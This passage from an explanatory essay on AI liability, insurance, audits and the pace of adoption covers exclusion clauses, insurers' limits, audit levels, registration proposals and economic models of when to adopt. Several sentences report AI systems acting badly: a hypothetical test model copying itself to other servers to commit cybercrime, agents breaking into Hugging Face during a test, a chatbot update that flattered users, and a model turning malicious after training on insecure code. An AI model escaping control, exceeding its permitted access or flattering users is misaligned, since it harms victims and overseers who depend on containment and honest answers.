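Insurers also have few past claims from which to estimate the risk. In a new market they usually sell small policies and learn from the claims that follow. That is a sensible way to find out how often a chatbot misquotes an air fare, but not to learn about an accident that could cost billions the first time it happens. For hurricanes and terrorism, insurers model how the damage would occur. Trout finds that they are fairly good at pricing dangers they have thought of, even rare ones such as nuclear accidents. They didn't foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the long closures during COVID-19, though he adds that governments and markets didn't either.

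Another difficulty is that clients who use the same AI model can all suffer losses at once. Imagine an insurer with 1,000 clients, each of which has a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. If the losses are unrelated, the insurer expects ten claims a year and will get more than 20 in fewer than one year out of 500. If every client uses the same AI model and the losses come only from a fault that affects them all at once, the insurer gets no claims in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 claims in the other. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer now needs $1 billion available instead of about $20 million.

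Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of claims at once from a fault in a widely used model. AI Central's *The coverage gap* relays his remarks.

Competition can lead insurers to demand less of their clients. An insurer entering a new market may charge too little to win clients and collect data on claims. If an insurer pays for work that makes a client safer, a rival can offer that client a lower premium without having paid for the work.

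Insurers also pay only for harm that their clients are legally liable for. Trout warns that an insurer can cut its costs by helping clients avoid lawsuits instead of accidents, and he cites research showing that lawyers hired by cyber insurers buried damaging information. Harm from a chatbot that flatters its users would not raise its developer's premium if no user sued successfully.

### Ordinary accidents and disasters

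Trout's question is when insurance reduces harm on balance, despite moral hazard. His answer is that it can do so only where something already makes companies too careless, and where insurers are in a position to correct it. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, though he states that it did not fund the research. He sorts accidents by who gets hurt and how badly, with these examples from AI:

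| | A customer is hurt | Someone else is hurt |
|---|---|---|
| **Small and frequent** | A user follows faulty advice and suffers minor harm | A model reproduces a stranger's copyrighted work |
| **Rare and over $100 million** | A coding agent puts a bug into a major technology platform, causing widespread shutdowns | A model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits major cybercrimes |

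Trout published the last example seven months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. He calls the whole bottom row catastrophic, but a $100 million accident would leave the courts and the economy working, so much of that row is harm short of catastrophe.

Trout expects little from insurers when accidents are small. Competition already pushes developers to stop their models inventing facts, because doing so would win customers, and businesses that want cover can increasingly buy it. Studies of pollution fit this view. Insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes made companies more careless and at best helped slightly, whereas insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced the damage. Trout therefore sees little reason to make insurance for ordinary accidents compulsory. His argument is weaker for harms that customers don't notice,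 such as chatbots slowly reinforcing users' delusions, which he mentions himself.

He sees much more scope in the bottom row, especially where the victims are strangers. Developers are racing for market share, and many of their founders are unusually optimistic. Safety research costs a lot up front, and rivals can copy the results. One developer's disaster could also ruin the whole industry's reputation, as the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident did for American nuclear power. An insurer that covered all the leading developers would gain when any of them used safety research, and would have no stake in which one won the race.

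Premiums alone would not slow that race, however. Suppose an early release adds $200 million to a developer's expected damages and $300 million to its profits. The developer gains $100 million whether it pays the $200 million in court or as a higher premium. An insurer changes the decision only if it does more than charge for the risk, such as refusing to cover the release. A refusal stops the release only if the law requires the developer to be insured.

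The usual argument for making insurance compulsory is the judgment-proof problem, because companies won't choose to insure against damages they could never pay. Weil would have coverage start only after a developer's own assets run out, which limits moral hazard.

Trout was surprised to conclude that inability to pay damages is not the main problem at the largest developers. He compared their finances with a $20 billion bill, about the most he thinks insurers could cover for one company, and judged that the technology giants could pay it. In 2025 he thought such a bill might still bankrupt Anthropic, but by October 2026 observers expected the company to be worth more than $1 trillion, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Trout thinks overconfidence, which leads people to buy too little insurance, and the race between developers are stronger reasons to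 make insurance compulsory.

Trout would require only the few most advanced developers to each carry at least about $2 billion of insurance against named disasters, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. Insurers could not exclude those disasters, and a developer could not meet the requirement through a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Trout contrasts this with a law that would make many companies buy about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm. Under that law, he argues, insurers would spread their attention thinly over many small clients and exclude the disasters if allowed to, while the largest developers would insure themselves.

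Insurers told Trout that a few of them might sell a few hundred million dollars of cover for 6% to 10% of that sum per year. He expects no insurer to sell much more than $500 million of cover. A leading developer could afford a $2 billion policy at 10%, or $200 million a year, if anyone offered one. He would prefer the developers to set up a mutual, an insurer they would own together. If they failed to do so, the government would force insurance companies to share the risk.

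The mutual is modelled on one that nuclear operators founded after the Three Mile Island accident. The nuclear mutual insures only members of an industry body that inspects their plants. But the plant already had liability insurance when the accident happened, and Trout admits that sceptics have a point there. Nuclear operators also answer to a federal regulator that can take away their licences, so their record doesn't show what insurers would achieve alone.

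A single insurer covering the whole industry could hold safety back. Courts deciding negligence cases tend to compare a company with the rest of its industry, so such an insurer may prefer modest standards. A mutual would also need protection from antitrust law, because its members would be rivals agreeing on how carefully to work. The subscribers who sued in September accuse four developers of a similar agreement. Trout thinks a government mandate could provide that protection.

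### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

Most business insurance policies don't mention AI, so they may cover harm it causes. Insurers have started to exclude this harm. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American insurers, published clauses that exclude harm arising from generative AI. The broadest clause removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation.

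State insurance filings contained 4,078 records of AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, 2,369 of them in force, according to Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. A filing allows an insurer to use a clause but doesn't show how many policies contain it. AIG told a regulator it had "no plans to implement" its exclusion immediately. In November, Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* still described the rollout as limited. A lawyer interviewed by Insurance Journal (2026) expects rapid adoption in most kinds of insurance, but notes that broad exclusions make a policy harder to sell.

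Some exclusions go much further than the standard clauses. The insurer W. R. Berkley has an exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies that applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI "by any person or entity", as quoted in National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. Wording that broad could apply to predictive text. Courts usually interpret unclear clauses in the policyholder's favour, so some of these exclusions may remove less cover than insurers hoped.

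Munich Re, Chubb and several start-ups sell insurance for AI, mostly for small and medium-sized losses. Some policies cover a model only if the client has declared it and uses it for the declared purpose. Others exclude systems whose behaviour the client can't explain, which could rule out most products built on large language models.

AI developers have found little insurance on the scale they need. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) reported that OpenAI had at most about $300 million of cover in October 2025, when it faced claims that could run to billions, and that it was considering using investors' money to pay them instead. A developer that can pay its own damages still has a financial reason to be careful, but it lacks an outsider with money at stake who inspects its work.

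When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned investors that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in National Law Review, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). Companies have legal reasons to list every risk in such a filing, but Trout's $20 billion ceiling supports the warning.

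### What an exclusion does to victims

Excluding AI from an insurance policy can make the insured company more careful. A business that learns it is no longer covered bears the risk itself, so it may use the technology less, supervise it better, or ask the developer to take responsibility. Moreira Tomei and colleagues report that some AI suppliers have promised customers unlimited compensation to keep their sales. Such promises shift the cost of harm to the company best able to fix the model.

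Clients learn less about a risk from an exclusion, though, than from a premium. A high premium would indicate how large the insurer thinks the risk is, and a discount would reward a careful client. The standard exclusion clauses treat careful and careless clients alike, and an insurer may exclude a risk because it is uncertain rather than large. Joe Lam, who helped write the clauses, argues that without exclusions insurers "might just walk away from the risk" altogether, which would leave businesses with less cover than they have now.

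The greater danger is to the people who get hurt. Trout cites some estimates that insurers pay 90% of the money that victims of civil wrongs receive. Suppose a builder uses an AI tool for one design decision on a balcony, and the balcony later collapses and causes a guest $2 million of injuries. With ordinary insurance, the guest might recover all of it. If the exclusion applies and the builder owns $150,000, she can get at most that from him, and she would have to prove a case against the tool's developer to get the rest. Rosanes reports that contractors can't buy a standard policy to replace the missing cover. Cyber insurance wouldn't usually help either, because it tends to exclude bodily injury.

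An insurance exclusion does little to make an AI builder careful if the builder has few assets to lose. Exclusions improve incentives most at companies that could have paid their victims without insurance.

### Audits, purchasing and investors

Insurers, business customers and investors all need to know whether a developer does what it says. Moreira Tomei and colleagues argue that auditing, purchasing rules and investors' checks can govern AI alongside insurance, but they don't claim that these are enough to protect society without regulation.

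For investors they use a standard formula:

V = E − λσ

A project's value to an investor is V = E − λσ, where E is its average return, σ is how widely the return varies, and λ is how much the investor dislikes uncertainty. For example, a risky AI project might return $10 million on average with a σ of $8 million, while a safer version returns $9 million with a σ of $4 million. If λ is 0.5, the risky project is worth $6 million and the safer one $7 million, so the investor prefers the safer one. In a boom, λ might fall to 0.1, and the investor would then prefer the risky project because it would be worth $9.2 million and the safer one $8.6 million.

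E includes only the investor's own returns, so harm to strangers counts only if the company is likely to pay for it. Anthropic's share sale is a recent test of how investors respond to disclosed risks. Nearly a third of the company's 335-page filing described risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", yet investors reportedly ordered about six times as many shares as were available. The warnings didn't deter these investors, though they may have accounted for the risks in the price they were willing to pay.

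A large buyer can make safety a condition of the contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recommends that governments do this by requiring audits of the AI they buy, especially for health and defence, and by requiring leading developers to have explicit insurance for AI risks. Its authors include Trout, as well as Weil, Ramakrishnan and Ball, who disagree about liability, though not every author endorses every claim.

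The paper defines an audit as a check of a developer's safety claims by independent experts using confidential information. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, which matters because the Hugging Face break-in began in a test, not in a product on sale. The paper sets out four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. The second, which the paper recommends that the most advanced developers reach soon, gives auditors more access and relies less on the company's word. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and only the fourth would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company.

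Auditors have an incentive to be lenient when the company they examine pays them and can hire someone more lenient next time. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers, and a body that audits the auditors. They also want research into other ways to pay auditors. Even an honest audit can go out of date within days, because developers keep changing their models.

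### Who is asking for auditors

On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company will also form an internal team and aim to have independent board members review its compliance by 31 January 2027.

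The promise adds a date to an accord that the companies signed with President Trump in September. CBS News's *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported that Trump called the accord's standards "morally binding". The accord seems to have no legal force, and El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* pointed out that nothing released by early October made anyone responsible for enforcing it.

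Some demand for outside checks comes from the market. Businesses want to know whether a chatbot will invent a refund policy, and insurers who cover that risk have a reason to test for it. But the six companies set a common deadline for hiring safety auditors after meeting government officials, not after customers or insurers insisted on one. The companies may also hope that auditors will win back customers' trust after this year's break-ins, or make binding rules less likely.

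The milestones Reuters reported don't specify how much the auditors may see, whether anyone will publish their findings, or what happens to a company that misses the deadline. A developer could therefore keep its promise by choosing and paying auditors who work at the lowest of the four levels and rely mostly on what the developer tells them.

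## Whether correction arrives before the harm has spread

Six companies have promised to hire auditors by the end of December, but hundreds of millions of people already use the models those auditors will examine. Customers and courts also tend to act late, because they mostly respond to harm that has already happened. The extent of that harm depends on how long they take to respond and how many people start using the product in the meantime.

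The belief that markets correct harm relies largely on trial and error. *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, explains which dangers can be handled this way. Humanity has lived through many car crashes, epidemics and industrial accidents, and has adjusted its habits after them. Trial and error does not work for existential risks, which could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, because there would be no second attempt.

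A society can by definition survive harm short of catastrophe, so it can also learn from it. That offers little comfort, because the society may lose many people first. Bostrom calls a danger "endurable" if humanity could eventually recover from it, though he adds that this doesn't make it acceptable. His examples include a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years.

### How delay multiplies injuries

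Suppose an AI product has 1 million users, and the number doubles every six months. It injures one person for every 10,000 years of use, so a million people using it for a year would suffer 100 injuries. Because the number of users quadruples each year, total injuries after T years would be about 72 × (4^T − 1).

| Correction comes after | Users by then | Injuries by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 million | 216 |
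| 2 years | 16 million | about 1,100 |
| 3 years | 64 million | about 4,500 |
| 4 years | 256 million | about 18,000 |
| 5 years | 1,024 million | about 74,000 |

The product is no more dangerous in the fifth year than in the first, but three-quarters of the injuries happen in that last year. If the number of users had stayed at 1 million, there would have been only 500 injuries in five years. No product's user numbers can keep doubling for long, because it runs out of people. But ChatGPT was already enormous in April 2025, and from then until November its user numbers grew at a rate that would double them in about ten months.

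The numbers get worse if injuries take time to appear. Suppose each injury shows up two years after the use that caused it. At the end of the third year, doctors have seen only the 216 injuries caused by use in the first year. Even if the company withdraws the product that day, about 4,300 more people will fall ill.

### Cigarettes, asbestos and a phone

Cigarettes were popular long before anyone had good evidence that they caused cancer. In 1950 the British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published one of the first strong studies of the link. Of the 649 men with lung cancer in their sample, 647 were smokers, but so were 622 of the 649 men without it. When nearly everyone smokes, a doctor who sees one patient at a time has little chance of spotting the connection.

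American cigarette consumption per adult rose until 1963. In 1964 the US Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health, endorsed the evidence that smoking is harmful, and consumption then fell. The share of American adults who smoked dropped from 42% in 1965 to 24% in 1998.

The courts contributed little to that drop. Smokers began suing in 1954, but an appeals court overturned the first jury award, $400,000 in 1988, and no smoker collected damages for harm from tobacco itself until 2001. State governments won a settlement in 1998 worth more than $200 billion over 25 years, which raised cigarette prices. By then scientists and health officials had already caused much of the drop by informing buyers of the dangers. Buyers still reacted slowly, partly because nicotine is addictive and partly because the companies spent decades disputing the evidence. In 2014 the Surgeon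 General estimated that smoking had killed more than 20 million Americans in the 50 years since the first report.

Most victims of asbestos were workers who had never chosen to buy it. In 1930 a British government study found scarred lungs in about a quarter of the 363 asbestos workers it examined. Britain introduced rules on factory dust the next year, but American use of asbestos kept growing until 1973. That year a federal appeals court upheld damages for the family of Clarence Borel, a Texas insulation worker. It was the first major victory against the makers of asbestos products, and thousands of other workers then sued.

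American use of asbestos fell by more than 90% over the next two decades. The courts deserve more credit for this than they do for cigarettes, though their effect is hard to separate from that of the federal limits on workplace exposure, which began in 1971. But liability came too late to make the industry pay in full. Johns-Manville, the largest American producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982, and in 1995 the trust that took over its debts to victims cut payments to 10% of each claim. Mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, usually appears decades after exposure. Britain banned the last common form of asbestos in 1999, yet the disease was still killing about 2,500 people a year there in the 2010s.

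Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 shows how quick correction can be. The phone went on sale on 19 August 2016, and within days some owners reported that theirs had caught fire. Samsung announced a recall of 2.5 million phones on 2 September. Some replacements caught fire too, American phone companies stopped issuing them, and on 11 October Samsung discontinued the model.

| Product | First strong evidence | First lasting success in court | When use fell |
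|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 1950 | 1998 for states, 2001 for a smoker | From the mid-1960s |
| Asbestos | 1930 | 1973 | From 1973 |
| Galaxy Note 7 | August 2016 | Not needed | October 2016 |

Owners, retailers and safety regulators corrected the problem of Samsung phones catching fire before any court had to. People could link the fires to the phones without a statistical study, everyone knew who had made them, and the same shops sold rival phones. Even so, Samsung's first remedy failed because the company had not fully understood the cause.

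A robot that stabs its owner would resemble the phone. If chatbots slowly weakened children's ability to learn, that would be closer to cigarettes, since researchers would struggle to find a comparison group of children who hadn't used chatbots. AI can be easier to withdraw than asbestos, which stays in the walls. Once OpenAI decided that a new version of GPT-4o was too flattering, it restored the previous one in about a day. When a company runs the software on its own computers, most of the delay comes from noticing the harm and agreeing to act.

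### Whether AI spreads slowly enough

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to have time to adapt to AI. They call it a "normal technology", a category in which they include technologies as important as electricity. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview with Persuasion, Narayanan says that many bottlenecks lie between a more capable model and a changed economy. He expects the effects, good and bad, to unfold over decades.

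AI may find promising drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years, a bottleneck that *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* (Neely, 2026) relays as an example from others. Those trials delay the benefits, but they also catch dangerous drugs before most patients take them. Ordinary companies face the same friction. In 2026, Mint's *Here's how long it will take for AI to reach its potential* reported that employees used AI for emails and meeting notes almost everywhere, but that this had not yet produced a clear surge in productivity across the economy.

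This argument is good for harms that arise when organisations hand important work to AI, because a hospital that takes five years to approve an AI surgeon can first watch what happens at other hospitals. It is much weaker for harms that need no organisation's approval. Grok's account on X posted 4.4 million images in nine days, and a lonely teenager can start confiding in a chatbot the evening he downloads it. A review on the legal site Jotwell makes a related point about policy, that the argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

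Slow spread today may also be a poor guide to the future. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *ai is not normal technology*, accepts that AI's effects may come gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The product in the table above also gains users gradually at first.

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), Johns Hopkins University legal scholar Hadfield doubts that normal legal methods will be enough even if there is time to use them. Hadfield argues that if AI develops as its builders expect, it will disrupt the courts and regulators that are supposed to correct its harms.

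One reason is that governments can't see what they would be regulating. A regulator can buy a car and crash-test it, and university engineers can build and test a different design. But universities can't afford to reproduce the largest AI models, and the companies that build them hold most of the knowledge about how they behave. Even the companies are sometimes surprised. Researchers who trained one model on examples of insecure computer code found that it also began suggesting that people in unhappy marriages hire a hitman.

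AI agents add a problem for the courts. Hadfield borrows a test from Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, in which an agent receives $100,000 and has to turn it into $1 million by selling things online. Such an agent might hire people, sign contracts with suppliers and choose whether to follow safety rules. If it sold a dangerous heater, the buyer would have to find out which person or company to sue, and she could not look this up in any public record.

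Hadfield proposes registration to fix this. Each agent would have a traceable identity, and a person or company would be accountable for it if the law made one liable. Developers of the most advanced models would confidentially tell the government what data they used, what tests they ran and what dangers they know of. Businesses would face penalties for buying an unregistered model. If a serious danger emerged, the government could suspend a model's registration, and customers would have to stop using it. In the example with 1 million users, a suspension after one year instead of two would prevent more than 800 injuries if officials knew about the danger by then.

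She would also have the government license private regulators to turn its goals into technical tests. For example, the government might require driverless cars to have fewer accidents than human drivers, and let competing regulators work out how to check. They could probably update their tests faster than a legislature can. But developers would choose their own regulator, so regulators might be tempted to go easy on their clients, as auditors are. To deter this, Hadfield proposes that regulators lose their licence if their methods fail to meet the government's goals.

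Hadfield disagrees less with Narayanan and Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology," than their slogans suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor have started a research lab on institutional bottlenecks, and according to Neely they think the useful question is how to redesign institutions such as clinical trials. Both sides therefore expect institutions to change. A slow spread of AI would give lawmakers more time to create something like Hadfield's registry, but it wouldn't make them act. When Hadfield wrote, the United States had no registration system specifically for AI.

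### Faster models and slower evidence

AI development itself has sped up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) reports that METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times and that METR credits AI with about 80% of the speed-up.

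METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next year, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. It warned that the benchmark index it used covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the improvement. Outsiders can't fully judge the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

METR's finding doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because it measures how fast models improve and their claim is about how fast society puts models to use. But faster improvement does create difficulties for courts and researchers. Nearly two years passed between Sewell Setzer's death and his mother's settlement with Character Technologies. At the doubled rate, models would improve as much in that time as they would have in almost four years at the old rate. The model in such a case might be several generations out of date by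 the end, and the developer could argue that the evidence has little relevance to its current products. Studies go out of date in the same way, as the 2025 measurements of flattery in chatbots already have. Rapid development can also help, because a developer that releases models often can fix a known fault in the next one.

### When waiting is worth it

If correction is slow, society could also slow adoption. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) built a mathematical model of when that makes sense. In their model, every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Their examples are mass unemployment, disinformation that damages democracy, and cyberattacks that disrupt production, all of which could fall short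 of catastrophe.

If the disaster comes, some sectors that have switched can't switch back. For instance, schools might be unable to get rid of chatbots after learning that they harm students. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so society becomes more confident as it waits. In the numerical example that Acemoglu and Lensman give, a sector should switch when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1) × Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

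The left side is the extra output from switching now, where Q_N is the sector's output with the new technology and Q_O is its output with the old one. The right side is the expected loss, where μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is how quickly a disaster would arrive if so, and η is the chance of being stuck with the technology. The bracket adds up what a stuck sector loses from then on, including the old technology's output and the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output, where δ is the damage per unit of that output. The new and old technologies grow at rates g_N and g_O, and ρ is the discount rate.

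Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% probability of disaster, an average wait of 20 years for it to arrive, and an even chance that a sector gets stuck. The damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. Their formula then gives these shares of the economy that should have switched:

| Years since the start | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
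|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

From about the third decade on, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. Damage grows with capability, so being stuck with a fast-improving technology is worse. Most of its benefits also lie far in the future, so a short delay loses little of the total. If METR is right about the pace of development, this is an argument for more caution. But the result holds only when the damage would be large. If the harm is smaller than the benefit, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

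Companies switch too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. In one version, a company's share is the square root of the total, so it bears 2 when the total damage is 4. With the slower-growing technology, such a company switches after about 29 years, though it should wait about 40. Making it liable for the full 4 would remove this gap, as long as it could afford to pay. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing early use at rates that vary by sector. Where that is impractical, they suggest banning the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

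The periods of 40 and 60 years depend on assumed values and are not forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the 20% by doubling a survey's median estimate of existential risk from AI, to allow for lesser disasters, and they stress how uncertain all these values are. They also assume that society learns about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology.

### Learning by use

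In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) changes that last assumption. In his model, people discover the harm only by using AI, and more use makes discovery more likely.

Suppose AI brings benefits of $10 billion a year, but there is a 35% chance that it also does $30 billion of damage. Using it for one year would lose $0.5 billion on average. If everyone uses it in the first year, society learns for certain whether it is harmful. If half do, society has an even chance of detecting any harm, and everyone adopts AI in the second year unless harm has appeared. The table shows the average result over the two years.

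| First-year use | AI can be withdrawn | AI cannot be withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 |
| Half | $2.75 billion | $1 billion |
| Full | $6 billion | −$1 billion |

If society can withdraw the AI, it should use the AI everywhere at once. It expects to lose money in the first year, but what it learns is worth more than the loss. If it can't withdraw the AI, a partial rollout is better. A laboratory test that always found the harm would be better than either rollout. Waiting a year for the result, and then adopting the AI only if it was safe, would be worth $6.5 billion whether or not society could withdraw it.

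Much depends on which harms a laboratory can find. Gans thinks testing before release works for products such as drugs and buildings, but less well when the harm comes from how people respond to AI. A social media algorithm might seem harmless in a short trial and still change how people behave once everyone uses it. OpenAI's update that made its model flatter users supports his view, since trial users liked it and the complaints came after the full release. The Hugging Face break-in is an awkward case for both approaches, because the test itself caused the damage.

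Gans's model overstates how much people learn from use. Gans assumes that once everyone uses a product, any harm becomes obvious within the period. But huge numbers of people smoked cigarettes for decades before there was good evidence of harm, and the popularity of cigarettes made the harm harder to see. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that society might learn from early use, and suggest experiments in a few sectors. These experiments would work best if researchers kept a comparison group and followed both groups long enough for harm to appear. A company racing to release its next model has little reason to do that.

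Whether an AI model can be withdrawn depends on how its developer releases it. The developer can replace a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. Changes in habits and skills are harder to classify as reversible or permanent. A company that has dismissed its human agents can hire again, but it may take years to rebuild what they knew.

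Delay also means losing benefits, and Gans objects that calls for a pause rely on uncertain harms while the benefits are already visible. He cites studies in which AI made workers more productive, especially the less skilled, and research on medical implants, where patenting fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. Some of the lost inventions might have helped patients, though we can't tell how many from the fall in patents.

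Suppose the developer of the product with 1 million users stopped accepting new users after the first year, when it had grown to 4 million, and researchers took four more years to find the fault. About 1,800 people would be injured instead of 74,000. But people would also lose about 720 million years of use, and most of them would never have been injured. That would be a serious loss if the product was a good tutor or a reliable source of medical advice.

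## Whether gains to many justify losses to a few

Whether it would be right to cap that product at 4 million users depends on whether benefits to some people can make up for harm to others. Philosophers and economists were debating that question long before chatbots existed.

### The case for accepting some harm

Marc Andreessen, a founder of the venture capital firm a16z, put the case bluntly in 2023. In June he published an essay on how AI can "make everything we care about better", which he discussed with a colleague in *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023). His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published that October, credits centuries of markets and innovation with the highest living standards in history, in a passage that Naked Capitalism's *Why Are Our Tech Overlords Who Promise Utopia So Eager to Build* (2025) quotes with disapproval. He expects AI to prevent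 deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, so he believes "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He calls deaths that AI would have prevented, had it not been suppressed, "a form of murder", as quoted in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Netscape founder Marc Andreessen*.

This is a serious argument if the word "murder" is removed. New technology has made most people much richer and healthier than their great-grandparents. Ladders, aspirin and swimming pools kill people every year, and hardly anyone wants to ban them. And a death because a drug arrived a year late is as much a loss as a death from drug poisoning, even if nobody can tell which patients the late drug would have saved.

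Fried (2015), a law professor at Stanford, points out in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation* that almost everything people do carries some risk of killing somebody, so a rule against imposing any such risk would forbid nearly all action. Fried argues that the only workable way to decide which risks to allow is to weigh the benefits to some people against the harm to others, and to count how many people are on each side.

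If a flu vaccine kills one person in a million and 10 million people receive it, each of them runs a negligible risk, but about ten will die. Fried points out that these are two descriptions of the same programme, so it makes no sense to approve of it under one and condemn it under the other, as many people do when they accept a tiny risk but not a certain death. A developer with hundreds of millions of users can be almost certain that someone will come to serious harm, but if that were enough to condemn a product, nobody could sell anything so widely used.

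### Adding up gains and losses

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test for changes that help some people and hurt others. A change passes the Kaldor–Hicks test if the winners could compensate the losers in full and still be better off, even if they never pay the losers anything.

Suppose 100 million people use an AI agent for a year and gain $200 each, while its mistakes cost 10,000 people $100,000 each. The gains come to $20 billion and the losses to $1 billion. The users could cover every loss by giving up $10 each, so the agent easily passes a cost-benefit test. It passes whether the 10,000 are a random draw of the users or all come from a group of 1 million people who don't use it.

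| | Losers are users | Losers are non-users |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk | 100 million | 1 million |
| Each one's chance of losing $100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Each one's expected loss | $10 | $1,000 |
| Each one's gain from the agent | $200 | $0 |
| Each one's expected result | gains $190 | loses $1,000 |
| Total gains minus total losses | $19 billion | $19 billion |

A user who understood the odds would probably accept them, but a non-user has no reason to accept a 1% chance of losing $100,000 so that strangers can each gain $200. The Kaldor–Hicks test treats the two cases alike because it depends only on total gains and losses.

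The American government has used a similar standard for decades. In 1981 President Reagan ordered federal agencies to choose regulations that maximise net benefits to society, and Presidents Clinton and Obama reaffirmed the approach (Morgan-Knapp 2015, *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*).

Defenders of such tests often say that people who lose from one change gain from others, so nearly everyone comes out ahead over a lifetime. Fried agrees that it makes sense to judge risks across many activities. But this doesn't help people who lose from most of those activities. A woman who uses no AI tools, but whose photographs, savings and job could be harmed by other people's use of them, could lose repeatedly.

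Measuring gains and losses in money also biases the test against the poor. In an example of Fried's, a toxic waste dump does the least measured damage next to a poor town, because land there is worth less. Similarly, a call centre worker's loss of $3,000 a year to an AI system counts for less than a lawyer's loss of $30,000, even if the worker suffers more.

### A gift that costs lives

Guido Calabresi, a law professor who later became a judge, used to ask his first-year students whether they would accept an evil deity's gift to society. The gift could be anything they liked that made life more pleasant, except something that saved lives. In exchange, the deity would pick a thousand young men and women at random every year to die horribly. In Calabresi's account, reprinted in Futility Closet's *The Evil Deity* (2010), nearly all the students refused and were shocked that anyone could ask.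 He then asked how the gift differed from the car, which at the time killed about 55,000 Americans a year.

Calabresi ruled out defending cars on the ground that they also save lives, for instance by getting people to hospital. A former student recalls in The Volokh Conspiracy that he told the class to assume that the lives saved did not make up for the deaths.

The exercise shows the students that society trades lives for convenience. It doesn't prove that they should have taken the gift, since they could just as well conclude that society tolerates too many road deaths. Calabresi's other example was the tunnel under Mont Blanc, which shortened the journey from Rome to Paris. Building it was known to kill about one worker per kilometre. According to *Pricelessness and Life* (Keating 2005), Calabresi saw a tragic conflict here, because people can't give up the ideal that life is beyond price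 but can't avoid putting a price on it.

But cars differ from the deity's gift. The deity demands a fixed number of deaths in exchange, whereas a carmaker gains nothing from a crash, and seat belts save lives without taking cars off the road. American road deaths had fallen to about 40,000 by the time Leonhardt (2021) wrote *A Fable for Our Times*, and nobody had to give up driving. Most people endangered by cars also ride in them, though a child hit on the pavement may have gained little from cars.

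So Calabresi's question supports accepting some deaths from a useful technology, but not deaths that somebody could prevent at little cost. An AI developer that points out that cars kill people too should be able to name a precaution it has taken that is comparable to fitting seat belts.

### What one person can object to

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon starts from the individual instead of total gains and losses. Under his theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if it breaks principles for living together that nobody could reasonably reject. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) explains the two rules this test depends on. First, people may object only on behalf of a single person, so they can't combine many small complaints into a large one. Second, it is unreasonable to reject a principle because it burdens you if every alternative would burden someone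 else much more.

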